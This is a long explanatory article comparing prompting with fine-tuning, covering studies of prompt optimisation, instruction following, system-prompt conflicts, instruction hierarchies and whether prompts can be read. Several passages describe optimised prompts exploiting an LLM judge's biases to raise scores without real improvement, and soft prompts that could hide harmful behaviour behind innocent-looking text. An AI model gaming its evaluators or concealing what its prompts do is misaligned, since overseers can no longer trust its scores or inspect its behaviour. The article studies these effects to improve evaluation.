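Several groups tested GEPA in 2026, with mixed results. *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps* (Giummarra, Baglieri and colleagues, 2026) applied it to two newer models, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen3.8-27B. It raised accuracy on a set of mathematics problems from 85.2% to 90.8% for DeepSeek and from 82.8% to 90.4% for Qwen. Much of DeepSeek's gain seems to have come from giving complete answers in the required format, whereas Qwen solved more problems than before.

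Neither model improved on HotpotQA. For Qwen, GEPA returned the starting prompt unchanged. The lack of improvement doesn't directly contradict the 2025 result, because Giummarra and colleagues supplied the relevant paragraphs along with eight irrelevant ones, so their models didn't have to write search queries. GEPA's prompt had explained that step in the original test.

For DeepSeek, GEPA did find a HotpotQA prompt that scored 1.3 points higher in validation, but it scored 0.8 points lower on new questions. Giummarra and colleagues estimate how large a gain to expect from luck alone. If k prompts are really no better than the original, the best of them will still appear to gain about

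(σ / √n) · √(2 ln k)

where n is the number of validation examples and σ is the standard deviation of the difference between the two prompts' scores on one example. With n = 100, k = 9 and σ = 18.1 points, this is 1.81 × 2.10 = 3.8 points. The gain of 1.3 points was therefore weak evidence of any improvement. In the DeepSeek mathematics test, the validation gain was 6.0 points and luck would account for about 3.4, and the improvement held up on new problems.

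They also tested SkillOpt, which edits a document of instructions that accompanies the prompt. On HotpotQA with Qwen, SkillOpt raised the score on its selection examples from 62.0 to 77.6 but lowered the score on new questions by 3.2 points.

The main method in *Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization* (2026) trains Qwen3-8B to approve of users' actions about as often as people do. The paper also tested GEPA, which searches for better prompts, as an alternative way to reach this goal. In about 8,000 evaluations, GEPA found no prompt that beat the original.

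The scoring may have contributed to this failure. GEPA's prompts earned a point each time the model's verdict matched one person's verdict on the same message, but the goal was to match an overall approval rate. A prompt could get the rate right and still disagree with that person on many messages.

GEPA usually adds less when it starts from a carefully written prompt. In *Reinforced Agent* (2026), GEPA improved a hand-written prompt for reviewing another model's use of software tools, raising the score from 91.0% to 92.5% on requests that needed a tool and from 87.6% to 90.4% on those that didn't. The prompt grew from 358 tokens to 1,599, which would add about 1.2 cents to each call at GPT-6 Astra's uncached price. The gain was larger in *GFlowPO* (2026), where GPT-4.1 averaged 71.2% on six reasoning tasks with manual prompts and 76.8% with GEPA's. The researchers had chosen tasks on which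 GPT-4.1 had room to improve.

These tests show when optimising a prompt helps, but most don't show whether training the model would have helped more. *Naive Prompt Optimization*, by Chang and Chen, does compare the two. According to the summary in Wahi's *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026), it found that a simpler prompt search than GEPA's was competitive and that GRPO did better on some tasks. Wahi suggests that such comparisons disagree because the methods differ in which behaviours they can produce, how efficiently they search for them and how much information they get from the scoring.

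### Facts in the prompt and facts in the weights

Developers also use both methods to give a model new information. The lamp shop could put a list of which bulb fits each lamp in the prompt, or fine-tune the model on that list. *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues, 2025) compared the two methods on Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, using made-up facts that could not have been in its training data.

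One test used 3,600 sentences about fictional celebrities, such as one naming Daphne Barrington as the director of a film. For some celebrities, the name always came before the description. The test reversed this order, giving the model a description and asking it to choose among four names. With the whole dataset in its prompt, the model was almost always right. After ordinary fine-tuning on the same sentences, it was almost always wrong, scoring below the 25% expected from guessing.

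Fine-tuning failed because its loss depends on word order. Training on "Daphne Barrington is the director" raises the probability of the description after the name, but the loss doesn't reward producing the name after the description. When the sentence is in the prompt, the model can attend to both the name and the description, whichever one the question asks for.

The dataset also contained celebrities whose names came last in some sentences, and the fine-tuned model always favored those names, whatever the description. This separate bias pushed the score below chance, so the near-zero result exaggerates the model's lack of knowledge compared with random guessing.

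Lampinen and colleagues fixed the problem by adding training data generated by a language model. The model rephrased and reversed each sentence. It was also given the whole dataset in context and wrote out what followed from combining the documents. Fine-tuning on the larger dataset then did about as well on the celebrity test as putting the facts in the prompt. For the lamp shop, this would mean adding "E14 bulbs fit the Oslo desk lamp" to a dataset that says "The Oslo desk lamp takes an E14 bulb".

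The difference was smaller in a more realistic dataset of 110 connected categories of animals and objects with invented names. Ordinary fine-tuning did better than chance on reversed facts, perhaps because related facts pointed to the same answer. Putting facts in the prompt still did moderately better, even with only an eighth of the documents included. Fine-tuning with the added data often did better than both. No method did well on categories that had only one fact in the data.

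All these results come from Gemini 1.5 models. The invented words may also have put the prompt at a disadvantage, since performance fell when the researchers replaced the celebrities' names with nonsense.

### Learning from experts' judgements

An expert's judgement may be harder to put into a prompt than facts are. *AI-Based Measurement of Innovation* tested this on two tasks, judging how innovative app updates were and how original the suggestions in product reviews were. The models did best after fine-tuning on labels from experts, though they also did well without it. Fine-tuning also reduced the differences between models.

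Adding worked examples to the prompt helped the original models only slightly, and helped most of the fine-tuned models even less. The researchers warn that such examples can bias a model towards similar cases. Experts had already checked the basic prompt, so other prompting techniques probably couldn't improve it much.

Airbnb's classifier fits this pattern. Fine-tuning seems most useful when a developer has many good judgements but can't fully explain them.

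### Using both methods

Fine-tuning and prompting can also work together. In Lampinen and colleagues' fix, a model writes inferences from facts in its prompt, and another model then trains on those inferences. This moves some of what a model can do with a prompt into the weights. Wahi also cites Soylu, Potts and Khattab (2024), who found that optimising both a system's prompts and its weights can help.

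*RLPE* (2026) combines the methods differently, using reinforcement learning to train a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model to write prompts for other models. Training changes the weights of the prompt-writing model but not those of the model that does the task. GEPA can compare its candidate prompts on validation examples before choosing one, but RLPE's prompt-writing model doesn't get that feedback.

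Wahi warns that combining methods can also spread mistakes. Suppose the lamp shop's LLM judge gives high marks to any reply that sounds sympathetic, even if it doesn't answer the question. An optimiser might add an instruction to express sympathy. If the shop then has the model write several replies to each message, keeps the ones the judge scores highest and fine-tunes on them, the habit becomes part of the weights, and deleting the instruction would no longer remove it.

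### Why different studies have different winners

The amount of data affects which method works better. Lampinen and colleagues also taught Gemini an invented procedure for transforming mathematical expressions. With only a few examples, putting them in the prompt generally worked better than fine-tuning. Adding more examples to the prompt made little difference, but fine-tuning kept improving with more data. AxBench's 72 training answers per concept may therefore have been too few to show what fine-tuning can do, while Airbnb had hundreds of thousands of examples. The number needed varies by task, though, and fine-tuned GPT models did well in the innovation study even with small training sets.

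Prompting depends more than fine-tuning on how capable the model already is. On some kinds of inference, a smaller, 8-billion-parameter version of Gemini 1.5 Flash did worse with the facts in its prompt than after ordinary fine-tuning, the opposite of the larger model's result. *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (2026) tested six prompt optimisers on eight models. GEPA had the highest median gain and improved six of the models, but the weakest models remained far behind. If prompting keeps improving as models become more capable, AxBench's results for Gemma 2 understate what prompting can do today.

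The effort researchers put into each method can also determine which one scores higher. Agrawal and colleagues showed how much a prompt search can change a score. They ran GEPA in reverse to find prompts that made a model perform worse without contradicting the task. The prompt it found added trivia about honey, the Nile and sleeping dolphins to the instructions. With this prompt, GPT-5 mini's score on AIME 2025 fell from 76% to 10%, mostly because the model ended its replies with the placeholder for the answer instead of the answer.

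*Optimization before Evaluation* (2026) found that optimising the prompt separately for each model greatly changed the models' ranking. A fair comparison of prompting with fine-tuning would need a similar search for good training settings, especially the learning rate. *Why Prompt Optimization Works, and Why It Sometimes Doesn't* (2026) reports that prompt revisions that improve one benchmark often fail on another, so success on one task may be a poor guide to success on the next.

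The choice of metric can change which method scores higher, even when the answers stay the same. Suppose method A includes the concept perfectly in half of its answers and omits it from the rest, but always answers the request fluently. Method B always includes the concept, but does so awkwardly and only partly answers the request.

| | Concept, instruction and fluency scores | Average of ordinary means | Average of harmonic means |
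|---|---|---|---|
| Method A | 2, 2, 2 for half of the answers; 0, 2, 2 for the rest | 1.67 | 1.00 |
| Method B | 1, 1, 2 for every answer | 1.33 | 1.20 |

Method B scores higher on AxBench's harmonic mean, and method A scores higher on the ordinary mean. The lamp shop might prefer the harmonic mean for a rule about refunds, where one failure can be expensive, and the ordinary mean for a trait like warmth.

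The judge can make mistakes too. Jørgensen and Hansen found AxBench answers that clearly included the right concept but still got a concept score of zero. Because the overall score is a harmonic mean, each such error makes that answer's overall score zero.

Optimising for a judge's approval can also exploit the judge's mistakes. In a production system that Wahi describes, a revised prompt used vocabulary that the LLM judge favoured, which raised the share of explanations it accepted from 23.1% to 80.0%. The system's precision at identifying defects did not change. Fine-tuning against the same judge could exploit the same weakness, so a developer comparing the two methods should also use a measure that neither was optimised for.

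## Measurements of finer control: degrees, many instructions and conflicts

The lamp shop wants its assistant to be warm, but too much warmth can put customers off as easily as too little. The shop also has several other requirements, and a customer may ask for something that conflicts with them. AxBench mainly checked whether a concept appeared in an answer, so its scores are a poor measure of this kind of control.

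### The right amount of a quality

In *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation* (2025), Chang, Schnabel and colleagues treat the qualities of a text as coordinates. They use four that a program can calculate (reading difficulty, formality, variety of vocabulary and length), each scaled from 0 to 1. A model receives a text at one point and a request to move it to another. The steering error is the straight-line distance between the requested point and the rewritten text's point.

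They split this error into two parts by drawing a line from the original text to the requested point:

miscalibration = the miss along the line / the distance requested

side effects = the distance from the line / the distance the text actually moved

Suppose a product description has a reading difficulty of 0.3 and a formality of 0.4, and a shop asks for the difficulty to be raised to 0.7 without changing the formality.

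| Rewrite | Difficulty | Formality | Steering error | Miscalibration | Side effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: harder, and much more formal | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.41 | 0.25 | 0.80 |
| B: slightly harder | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.30 | 0.75 | 0 |
| C: an exact copy | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.40 | 1.00 | 0 |

Rewrite A falls 0.1 short of the requested 0.4, so its miscalibration is 0.1/0.4 = 0.25. It moved a total distance of 0.5, of which 0.4 was sideways, so its side effects are 0.4/0.5 = 0.80. A and C have almost the same steering error, although A changed too much and C changed nothing.

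The main test used 2,048 requests, each for changes to three of the four qualities. Larger models came closer to the requested amount, with median miscalibration of 0.667 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.455 for the 70B version. Side effects stayed high, with a median of 0.718 even for Llama 3.3 70B, the best of the Llama models. When that model was asked only for harder text, the text usually became more formal too. Its steering error was 0.404 when it was asked to move difficulty and formality in the same direction and 0.535 when it was asked to move them in opposite directions.

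Llama 3.1 8B's miscalibration fell from 0.667 to 0.444 when the prompt gave more specific instructions and did not include a line telling the model to change nothing else. But side effects remained severe with every prompt.

Best-of-N sampling worked better. In this method, the model writes N answers and a program keeps the one with the lowest steering error. With four attempts, Llama 3.1 8B had a median error of 0.404, compared with 0.429 for a single attempt by GPT-4.1. The small model could therefore write better answers but rarely did. Each doubling of N cut the error by at most 0.031, so further gains soon require many more attempts.

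Chang and colleagues then fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B by reinforcement learning, using a LoRA adapter and a reward for low steering error. This test was simpler, with two qualities and a request to change one of them. The table shows averages on texts the model had not seen in training.

| Method | Steering error | Miscalibration | Side effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.300 | 0.986 | 0.147 |
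| Best of 128 answers | 0.210 | 0.683 | 0.121 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.119 | 0.294 | 0.160 |

Training greatly improved the amount of change but did not reduce side effects. The original model's low figure for side effects is partly misleading because that model returned 13.2% of the texts unchanged, as in rewrite C. The trained model never returned a text unchanged.

The paper also credits training with separating the two qualities, because side effects no longer depended on whether a request moved them in the same direction or in opposite ones. But most of that gap closed because side effects rose from 0.216 to 0.322 for the easier requests, which moved both qualities in the same direction. For requests in opposite directions, side effects fell only from 0.330 to 0.317.

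The comparison also put prompting at a disadvantage, because best-of-N and reinforcement learning both used the scoring formula, while the prompted model had to infer the degree meant by "slightly" or "much". Chang and colleagues did not try a prompt optimiser such as GEPA, which could have learned from the same scores.

People's impressions are harder to control than a readability score. When Fadaei and colleagues prompted models to seem "neither masculine nor feminine", the average rating was 2.73 on a scale from 0 (very masculine) to 6 (very feminine), slightly on the masculine side of the midpoint. Equal steps in the prompt also changed ratings more in the middle of the scale than at the ends. This may be partly because nobody can give a rating below 0, so any disagreement at that end raises the average.

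Participants' ratings depended on what the model talked about as well as its style. One participant rated a "very feminine" chat partner as slightly masculine because it knew about mixed martial arts.

### Hundreds of instructions at once

Jaroslawicz, Whiting and colleagues (2025), in *How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?*, introduced IFScale, a test in which a model writes a business report that must include a list of exact words. Each word counts as one instruction, and a program checks the report for it. They tested 20 models with lists of 10 to 500 words. The table shows the percentage of listed words included by some of these models.

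| Model | 10 words | 100 words | 250 words | 500 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100 | 98.4 | 84.8 | 68.9 |
| o3, high reasoning effort | 100 | 98.2 | 97.8 | 62.8 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 100 | 94.8 | 72.9 | 52.7 |
| GPT-4.1 | 98.0 | 95.4 | 74.0 | 48.9 |
| GPT-4o | 94.0 | 49.0 | 22.2 | 15.4 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 100 | 27.2 | 9.3 | 6.7 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3, which reason before they answer, were almost perfect up to 150 words or more and then declined. GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet declined steadily. GPT-4o and Llama 4 Scout lost most of their accuracy early and then levelled off.

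Models also tended to miss more words near the end of the list than near the start. Jaroslawicz and colleagues found that GPT-4.1 mini's error rate in the last third of the list was 1.5 times its rate in the first third when the list had 50 words, 3.4 times with 100 and 1.6 times with 500. In most models the bias peaked at around 150 to 200 words and faded once the models were missing words throughout the list. Putting the most important instructions first therefore helps most with lists of medium length.

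These scores are out of date. Arize's *Models got an order of magnitude better at following instructions* describes a rerun from May 2026, in which newer models included all 500 words. The company, which sells tools for monitoring AI systems, had to extend the vocabulary to 10,000 words to find their limits. DeepSeek V4 Pro began to omit words at about 750 and left out nearly half at 2,000. Claude Opus 4.7 included about half of 5,000. GPT-5.5 included 99% of the words up to 5,000, apart from one dip, but beyond that it sometimes stopped partway with a message that the request was impractical. Gemini 3.1 Pro did very well up to 5,000, but with longer lists it sometimes used its whole output allowance on reasoning and wrote little or no report.

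Arize concludes that developers can now write much longer prompts, but acknowledges that the test covers only whether a model includes named items. Including named items is one of the easiest kinds of instruction to follow. In *When Instructions Multiply* (2025), GPT-4o included required keywords 98% of the time when that was its only instruction, but met a required number of sentences only 73% of the time. A model can also work through a list of words one by one, whereas "be brief" applies to the whole answer and conflicts with most other instructions.

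A model can also score high on each instruction but still break at least one in many of its answers. If it follows each of 80 rules 95% of the time, and the failures are independent, it follows all of them in only 1.7% of its answers (0.95⁸⁰). *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) gave five models between 10 and 160 rules. Kutomanov (2026) reports in *Instruction Capacity* that by 80 rules, almost no answers from any model followed every rule, whatever the format of the prompt.

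Kutomanov tries to give each model a single capacity figure. The model has to copy a meaningless text while replacing certain words, and each replacement rule counts as one unit. GPT-4o mini could apply 37 or 38 rules with 95% accuracy, but only 18 or 19 when every word in the text needed replacing. On IFScale, the same model included only 66% of the words when told to include 50. Its capacity depends on the task, so a developer can't take a limit from one of these tests and apply it to a system prompt.

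### Conflicts between the system prompt and the user

A system prompt may ask for at least ten sentences when the user wants fewer than five. In *Control Illusion*, Geng, Li and colleagues (2025) tested six models from 2024 on conflicts like this. They combined 100 writing tasks with six pairs of incompatible instructions about language, capitals, length or keywords. They tested each pair both ways, with one instruction in the system prompt and the other in the user's message, and used a program to check which one the answer followed.

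The table shows how often four of the models followed the right instruction. In the first column, there was no conflict. In the other columns, instructions conflicted, and the right one was in the system prompt.

| Model | No conflict | Conflict | System prompt adds "You must always follow this constraint" | Numbered instructions and a stated priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 90.8% | 47.0% | 63.8% | 71.4% |
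| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 84.2% | 20.3% | 32.6% | 76.8% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 89.9% | 14.2% | 31.7% | 75.8% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 86.4% | 10.1% | 11.8% | 38.7% |

A model that always followed the instruction it favoured, regardless of who gave it, would score 50%. Scores of 10% to 20% therefore mean that the models usually followed the user's instruction or satisfied neither. They also had strong preferences. For example, all of them favoured lowercase over capitals, whichever the system prompt required.

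The last column shows that clearer prompts helped a lot, but the method is impractical because it also involved numbering the user's instruction. The statement of priority worked about as well in the user's message as in the system prompt, so its wording mattered more than its position.

A model is sometimes right to follow the user's request over the prompt. A customer who asks for detailed wiring instructions should probably get a long answer, even though the lamp shop's prompt asks for brief ones. But a customer's request should not override the shop's rule about refunds.

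*A Closer Look at System Prompt Robustness* (Mu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) used more realistic prompts, adapted from assistants that people had published online. In one case, the system prompt limited the assistant to writing sales emails, and the user asked it to write an email to Apple's chief executive requesting help cancelling a subscription. GPT-4o declined, but Llama 3.1 8B wrote the email.

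Researchers wrote 239 test messages, some in line with the system prompt and others in conflict with it. GPT-4o passed 65.3% of these tests, o3-mini, a reasoning model, passed 83.3%, and Llama 3.1 8B passed 47.3%. The researchers then trained the Llama model on examples that included system prompts from 1,850 assistants, with user messages that either respected or conflicted with them. Supervised fine-tuning raised its score only to 50.6%, but adding preference training (DPO) raised it to 66.9%, about the same as GPT-4o.

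A second set of tests placed examples of unrelated tasks, such as translation, in the conversation to see whether the model would stick to its instructions. Supervised fine-tuning alone cut the score from 61.9% to 29.2%, but adding preference training raised it to 81.0%. Bad answers may be especially useful as training examples for rules that an answer either follows or breaks.

### Training a model to rank instructions

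Researchers call a ranking like OpenAI's chain of command an instruction hierarchy. *IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues, 2026) defines OpenAI's version as a procedure. The model starts with every possible answer and goes through the instructions from the highest rank to the lowest. At each step it keeps only the answers that satisfy the instruction, but if none would be left, it ignores that instruction. For example, a lamp shop might tell the model not to promise refunds. If a customer then asks for a reply in French, the model should comply, because a French reply can still avoid promising a refund. If the customer asks for a promise of a refund, no remaining answer fits, so the model should ignore the request.

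Researchers trained GPT-5-Mini by reinforcement learning on simple tasks with conflicting messages. A program graded every answer, because a model can learn to exploit an LLM judge's mistakes. The researchers also included harmless requests that looked forbidden, so the model could not succeed by refusing everything.

| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt against user | 0.84 | 0.95 |
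| Developer's instructions against user | 0.83 | 0.95 |
| System prompt against developer's instructions | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| Mu and colleagues' written tests | 0.82 | 0.89 |
| Share of chat answers preferred to those of OpenAI's o1 | 0.71 | 0.66 |
| Score for users' preferences | 0.46 | 0.40 |

OpenAI separates its own system-level instructions from those of the developer who builds a product. After training, the model followed the hierarchy more reliably, but its ordinary chat answers became somewhat less appealing. Before training, it had already scored well above GPT-4o's 65.3% on Mu and colleagues' tests, though the two teams may not have scored them in exactly the same way.

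In October 2026, Chen, Kariyappa and colleagues reported gains from much stranger training data in *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts*. In one example, the system prompt tells the model to put the user's message inside text tags, while the user tells it to swap capitals and lowercase letters in the system prompt. The model should put the user's instruction inside the tags without following it. They generated 9,544 such pairs and used them for preference training with LoRA adapters.

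Conflict resistance is a model's score with a conflict divided by its score on the same task without one. A model that scores 80% normally and 40% under conflict has a resistance of 50%. Across four benchmarks with other kinds of conflict, training raised average resistance by 34.3 points for Qwen3.5-9B and 19.4 points for Gemma4-12B. For example, when a text for translation contained a question, the original Qwen model answered the question, while the trained one translated it.

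A ratio like this can also rise because the model gets worse at tasks without conflicts. That seems to explain little of the gain, since average scores on those tasks rose by 1.7 points for Qwen and fell by 1.1 for Gemma. In a few cases resistance exceeded 100%, meaning the model did better with a conflict than without one. Chen and colleagues think the training data should also include examples without conflicts.

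A shop that rents a model gets the benefit of such training without doing any itself.

### How long a tone lasts

SEQUOR, a 2026 benchmark, tests whether models keep following requirements about style, language or format over a 50-turn conversation. According to Kutomanov's summary of the results, accuracy fell between the first turn and the last by more than 11% with a single requirement and by more than 38% with several. Replacing a requirement partway through restored the original accuracy, but accuracy then declined faster.

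Part of the problem is that the instruction gets further from the model's next reply as the conversation grows. In MMMT-IF, an earlier benchmark that Kutomanov also describes, models received new formatting requirements during conversations of up to 20 turns. The share of requirements they met fell from 81% at the first turn to 64% at the twentieth. Repeating all of them at the end of the input raised the share by 22.3 points on average. The lamp shop could repeat its 35-token prompt before every reply at almost no cost.

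A fine-tuned tone might last longer than a prompted one, because the changed weights act on every token throughout the conversation. But a long conversation also gives the model more text to imitate, including the customer's messages and its own earlier replies. Mu and colleagues found that their fine-tuned Llama model strayed from its instructions more often as they added more examples of unrelated tasks to the conversation as separate turns. This is only indirect evidence, because that model was trained to obey system prompts rather than to keep a particular tone. None of these studies directly compared a prompted tone with the same tone produced by fine-tuning, for example by rating both at the first and fiftieth turns.

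Prompts and training can also have conflicting effects on a model's tone. *Chunky Post-Training* (2026) searched for unintended habits that models picked up from their training data. Adding Anthropic's published system prompts made these habits much rarer in Claude models but did not eliminate them. They might become more common again if a system prompt loses influence during a long conversation, though the study did not test this.

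### What an LLM judge can measure

LLM judges do best with specific questions. Mu and colleagues gave GPT-4o a list of the rules in each system prompt and asked whether an answer passed. Its verdicts matched the researchers' own on 94% of 134 answers.

Judges can also be far too generous. Kutomanov reports that in the experiments in *When Instructions Multiply*, a judge rated 65.7% of answers as following all ten of their instructions, while a program put the figure at 21.3%. If the instructions were equally hard and independent, these figures would correspond to success rates of 96% and 86% on each one. An error of ten points per instruction can therefore grow to 44 points when an answer has to satisfy all ten.

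No such program can check a judge of warmth, so the only useful standard is human opinion. If a judge's choices match people's when picking the warmer of two replies, it can show that a prompt or a fine-tune moved the tone in the right direction. But this match doesn't establish that the judge's scores are evenly spaced, and measuring miscalibration requires even spacing. People also disagree with one another. In Fadaei and colleagues' experiment, women and men gave similar ratings at the extremes but different ones in between, so the right amount of a quality depends partly on the audience.

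SEQUOR used an LLM judge to score long conversations. If the judge's strictness changes as the transcript grows, part of the measured decline could come from the judge. Researchers could check for this by showing the judge the same reply after a short conversation and after a long one.

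## Inspection studies: whether a prompt or a weight change can be read

Prompts are written in words, so they seem easier to interpret than weight changes, but reading the lamp shop's prompt explains the assistant's behaviour only if the model acts on what the words mean. Researchers have tested whether models do this by giving them irrelevant, misleading or contradictory text and checking whether the answers change to match.

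### Instructions that don't fit the task

In *Do Prompt-Based Models Really Understand the Meaning of Their Prompts?*, Webson and Pavlick (2021) used a task in which a model reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second. They wrote more than 30 templates, in five categories, to go around the sentences.

| Category | Example of the added text |
|---|---|
| Instructive | Are we justified in saying that…? |
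| Moderately misleading | Can that be paraphrased as…? |
| Extremely misleading | Is this a sports news? |
| Irrelevant | A remark about boiling bonito flakes for stock |
| Null | Nothing |

One study trained several models on up to 256 examples with each prompt template, and put 16 examples in GPT-3's prompt. The models learned just as fast with irrelevant templates as with instructive ones. Misleading templates slowed some models down but made no practical difference to GPT-3. Most models did much worse with no added text.

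The examples came with correct answers, so a model could have learned the task from those and made little use of the instruction. Tests without examples avoid this problem, but most of the models then did little better than chance. The best exception was T0++, an 11-billion-parameter model trained to follow instructions. It responded differently to the different categories, but it scored 78% when the template asked whether the text was grammatical, the same as with a proper instruction. A model that judged the grammar would have scored 52.7%.

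People also cope well with irrelevant instructions. Webson, Loo and colleagues (*Are Language Models Worse than Humans at Following Prompts?*, 2023) gave similar prompts to paid online workers. When a complaint about Middle English grammar separated the two sentences, people still judged correctly whether one implied the other 79% of the time, compared with 75% for GPT-4. The 2021 paper had described a person scoring 72% with that prompt as hard to imagine, though the later study used easier sentences.

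Misleading instructions are a better test because people followed them. T0++ and Flan-T5, another instruction-trained model, often kept judging implication instead of doing what the instructions said. GPT-4 behaved more like people, but its results varied widely between instructions.

In a similar test on newer models, Farajidizaji and Raina (2026, *Task Competence Is Not Instruction Following*) told Qwen3.5 models to choose a wrong option, report the opposite of a text's sentiment, or double the answer to a sum. The table shows how often a model gave the correct answer anyway, counting only questions it could answer under normal instructions.

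| Parameters | Reading questions | Science questions | Film reviews | Arithmetic (MultiArith) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 billion | 95.7% | 79.8% | 93.6% | 60.7% |
| 4 billion | 80.7% | 36.1% | 36.8% | 19.9% |
| 9 billion | 25.1% | 20.1% | 49.9% | 5.2% |
| 27 billion | 4.2% | 0.5% | 8.6% | 17.7% |

The largest model usually followed the instruction, and the smallest mostly kept doing the familiar task. These results are averages over three wordings of each instruction. For the 9-billion-parameter model on sentences from financial news, the standard deviation between wordings was 47 points, so a clear instruction could work in one wording and fail in another. The models also answered without written reasoning, which probably made it harder for them to work out the right answer and then avoid giving it.

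### Wrong labels and swapped definitions

Few-shot examples are also readable, but whether their answers are correct can matter less than a reader would assume. Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, replaced the correct labels with random ones in prompts that usually contained 16 examples. They tested six models, each with two ways of choosing an answer. Across 26 datasets, random labels lowered scores by only 0 to 5 points. In most cases, replacing the example texts with unrelated sentences lowered scores more, by 3 to 16 points. They concluded that examples mainly show a model the possible labels, the kind of input text and the format.

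Random labels are a mild test, however, because about half of them will be right by chance in a task with two labels. When every label was wrong, GPT-J lost nearly 10 points on classification. The GPT-3 in these tests was also the base version, without instruction training.

Wrong labels reduced accuracy much more in a newer instruction-trained model. *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (Krishna Kumar, 2025) gave Llama 3.1 8B Instruct eight examples for each of eight tasks. Average accuracy was 69.5% with no examples, 79.3% with correctly labelled examples and 52.8% with systematically flipped labels. On film reviews, 52.6% of the answers followed the flipped labels, so the model only partly adopted the rule in the examples.

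Krishna Kumar concludes that models of this size cannot learn a flipped rule, but the main evidence is a measure that is always zero, because it counts only answers that match both the true label and the flipped one, and no answer can match both. *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) reports that small models did learn flipped labels on some tasks.

*In-Context Fixation* (Liu, 2026) also found that random labels did little harm in models of up to 8 billion parameters. But when all eight examples had the same wrong label, accuracy fell to 12% or less. With nonsense labels such as "foo" and "vex", the models gave the right word a probability below 0.2%. Most of the models tested were base models. The normal chat format reduced the problem in one instruction-trained Llama model but did not remove it.

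Developers often include definitions as well as examples in a prompt. Mishra, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?*, swapped the definitions given to models that sort political texts into categories, so that "rally" might be defined as a march. They then checked whether the answers followed the label's usual meaning or the swapped definition. The table shows Mistral-7B's results over ten different swaps. The remaining answers matched neither meaning.

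| Texts | Followed the definition in the prompt | Kept the label's original meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Reports of protests | 10.8% | 55.8% |
| Reports of political violence | 12.9% | 20.9% |
| Party manifestos | 3.2% | 30.3% |

In a smaller test with one swap, a larger model, Llama 3.3 70B, followed the new definitions for 24.5% of protest reports and kept the original meanings for 57%. Fine-tuning made two smaller models more accurate under the normal definitions, but it also made them keep the original meanings 5 to 29 points more often when the definitions changed.

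Examples had a much larger effect than definitions. When the retrieved examples still had their old labels, Mistral's score for following fully swapped definitions was about 0.02 out of 1. Relabelling the same examples to match the definitions raised it to between 0.49 and 0.70. This is evidence against the idea that labels in examples barely matter.

A human reader might mistake a swapped definition for a typing error, so the test is harsher than most real prompts. The lamp shop is more likely to stretch a word's meaning, for example by defining "refund" to include exchanges. Mishra and colleagues did not test this, but their results suggest checking that exchanges go into the refund queue, and adding a few labelled examples if they don't.

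### Soft prompts that can be matched to any text

A soft prompt has no words, but a developer can try to translate it by replacing each vector with the word whose vector has the largest dot product with it. *Prompt Waywardness* (Khashabi, Lyu and colleagues, 2021) showed that the result can be almost any text.

They trained soft prompts for GPT-2 Large on five classification tasks. Besides the usual loss, they added a penalty for moving away from the vectors of a text they had chosen:

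total loss = task loss + 0.01 × distance from the chosen text

The study used 62 chosen texts: 32 instructions for other tasks and 30 random sentences. The trained prompts usually translated back into the chosen text almost word for word, and accuracy fell by less than 2% on average. One prompt sorted news stories by topic with 89.2% accuracy, although it translated to an instruction to draw a conclusion from two facts. Prompts matched to a true description of the task did no better than prompts matched to irrelevant text.

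This is possible because many different vectors translate into the same word. Suppose the vector for "refund" is (1, 0) and the vector for "lamp" is (0, 1). A soft-prompt vector of (0.9, 0.2) has dot products of 0.9 and 0.2 with them, so it translates as "refund". The vector (5, 3) also translates as "refund", but the network may respond to it very differently. Training can search all the vectors that translate as "refund" for one that does the task.

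The researchers looked for these prompts deliberately, so ordinary soft prompts may not have such misleading translations. But a supplier could use the same method to give a harmful soft prompt an innocent translation. The experiments covered only GPT-2 models with up to 1.5 billion parameters, though the geometric argument applies to any model whose soft prompts are translated this way.

### Evil twins

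Prompts made of ordinary tokens can be unreadable too. Melamed, McCabe and colleagues (2023), in *Prompts have evil twins*, searched for garbled strings that have nearly the same effect as a normal prompt:

1. They gave the normal prompt to a model, usually Vicuna-7B, and collected 100 answers.
2. They started from some other string, such as GPT-4's guess at the original prompt.
3. They repeatedly swapped tokens in that string, using the model's gradients to find swaps that made the 100 answers more probable.

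They measured similarity with the KL divergence, as in the training experiments. Here it is the average difference between a whole answer's log probabilities under the two prompts, taken over answers to the normal prompt.

| Prompt | KL divergence |
|---|---|
| "Describe the star formation process." | 0 |
| GPT-4's guess: "What leads to the creation of new stars?" | 16.3 |
| A garbled string that includes "cation of stars efect" | 4.4 |

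A typical answer is about 80 times less probable with the garbled string than with the original prompt, and about 12 million times less probable with GPT-4's guess. These differences build up over the whole answer. In a 200-token answer, a factor of 12 million would correspond to each token being only about 8% less probable on average.

The garbled strings beat GPT-4's guesses in 92% of comparisons, but those guesses were loose paraphrases, and closer ones might have done better. For a prompt asking for two ways to aerate soil, for example, GPT-4 suggested a question about aerating soil in a garden and left out the number.

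Many twins keep a recognisable word or two, such as "stars" or "aerate", but the other tokens also affect the model's behaviour. When Melamed and colleagues replaced one token at a time with a placeholder, the behaviour generally changed more for the garbled prompts than for the normal ones. *Evil twins are not that evil* (2024), a later study of machine-generated prompts, takes the star example as a sign that researchers still don't understand something fundamental about how models process language.

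The strings also worked on models they were not made for. GPT-4, acting as judge, gave its top mark to 75% of the answers from Google's Gemini Pro, but only 36% of those from Claude 3 Haiku. These models are now old, and the study doesn't show how well current ones respond to such strings.

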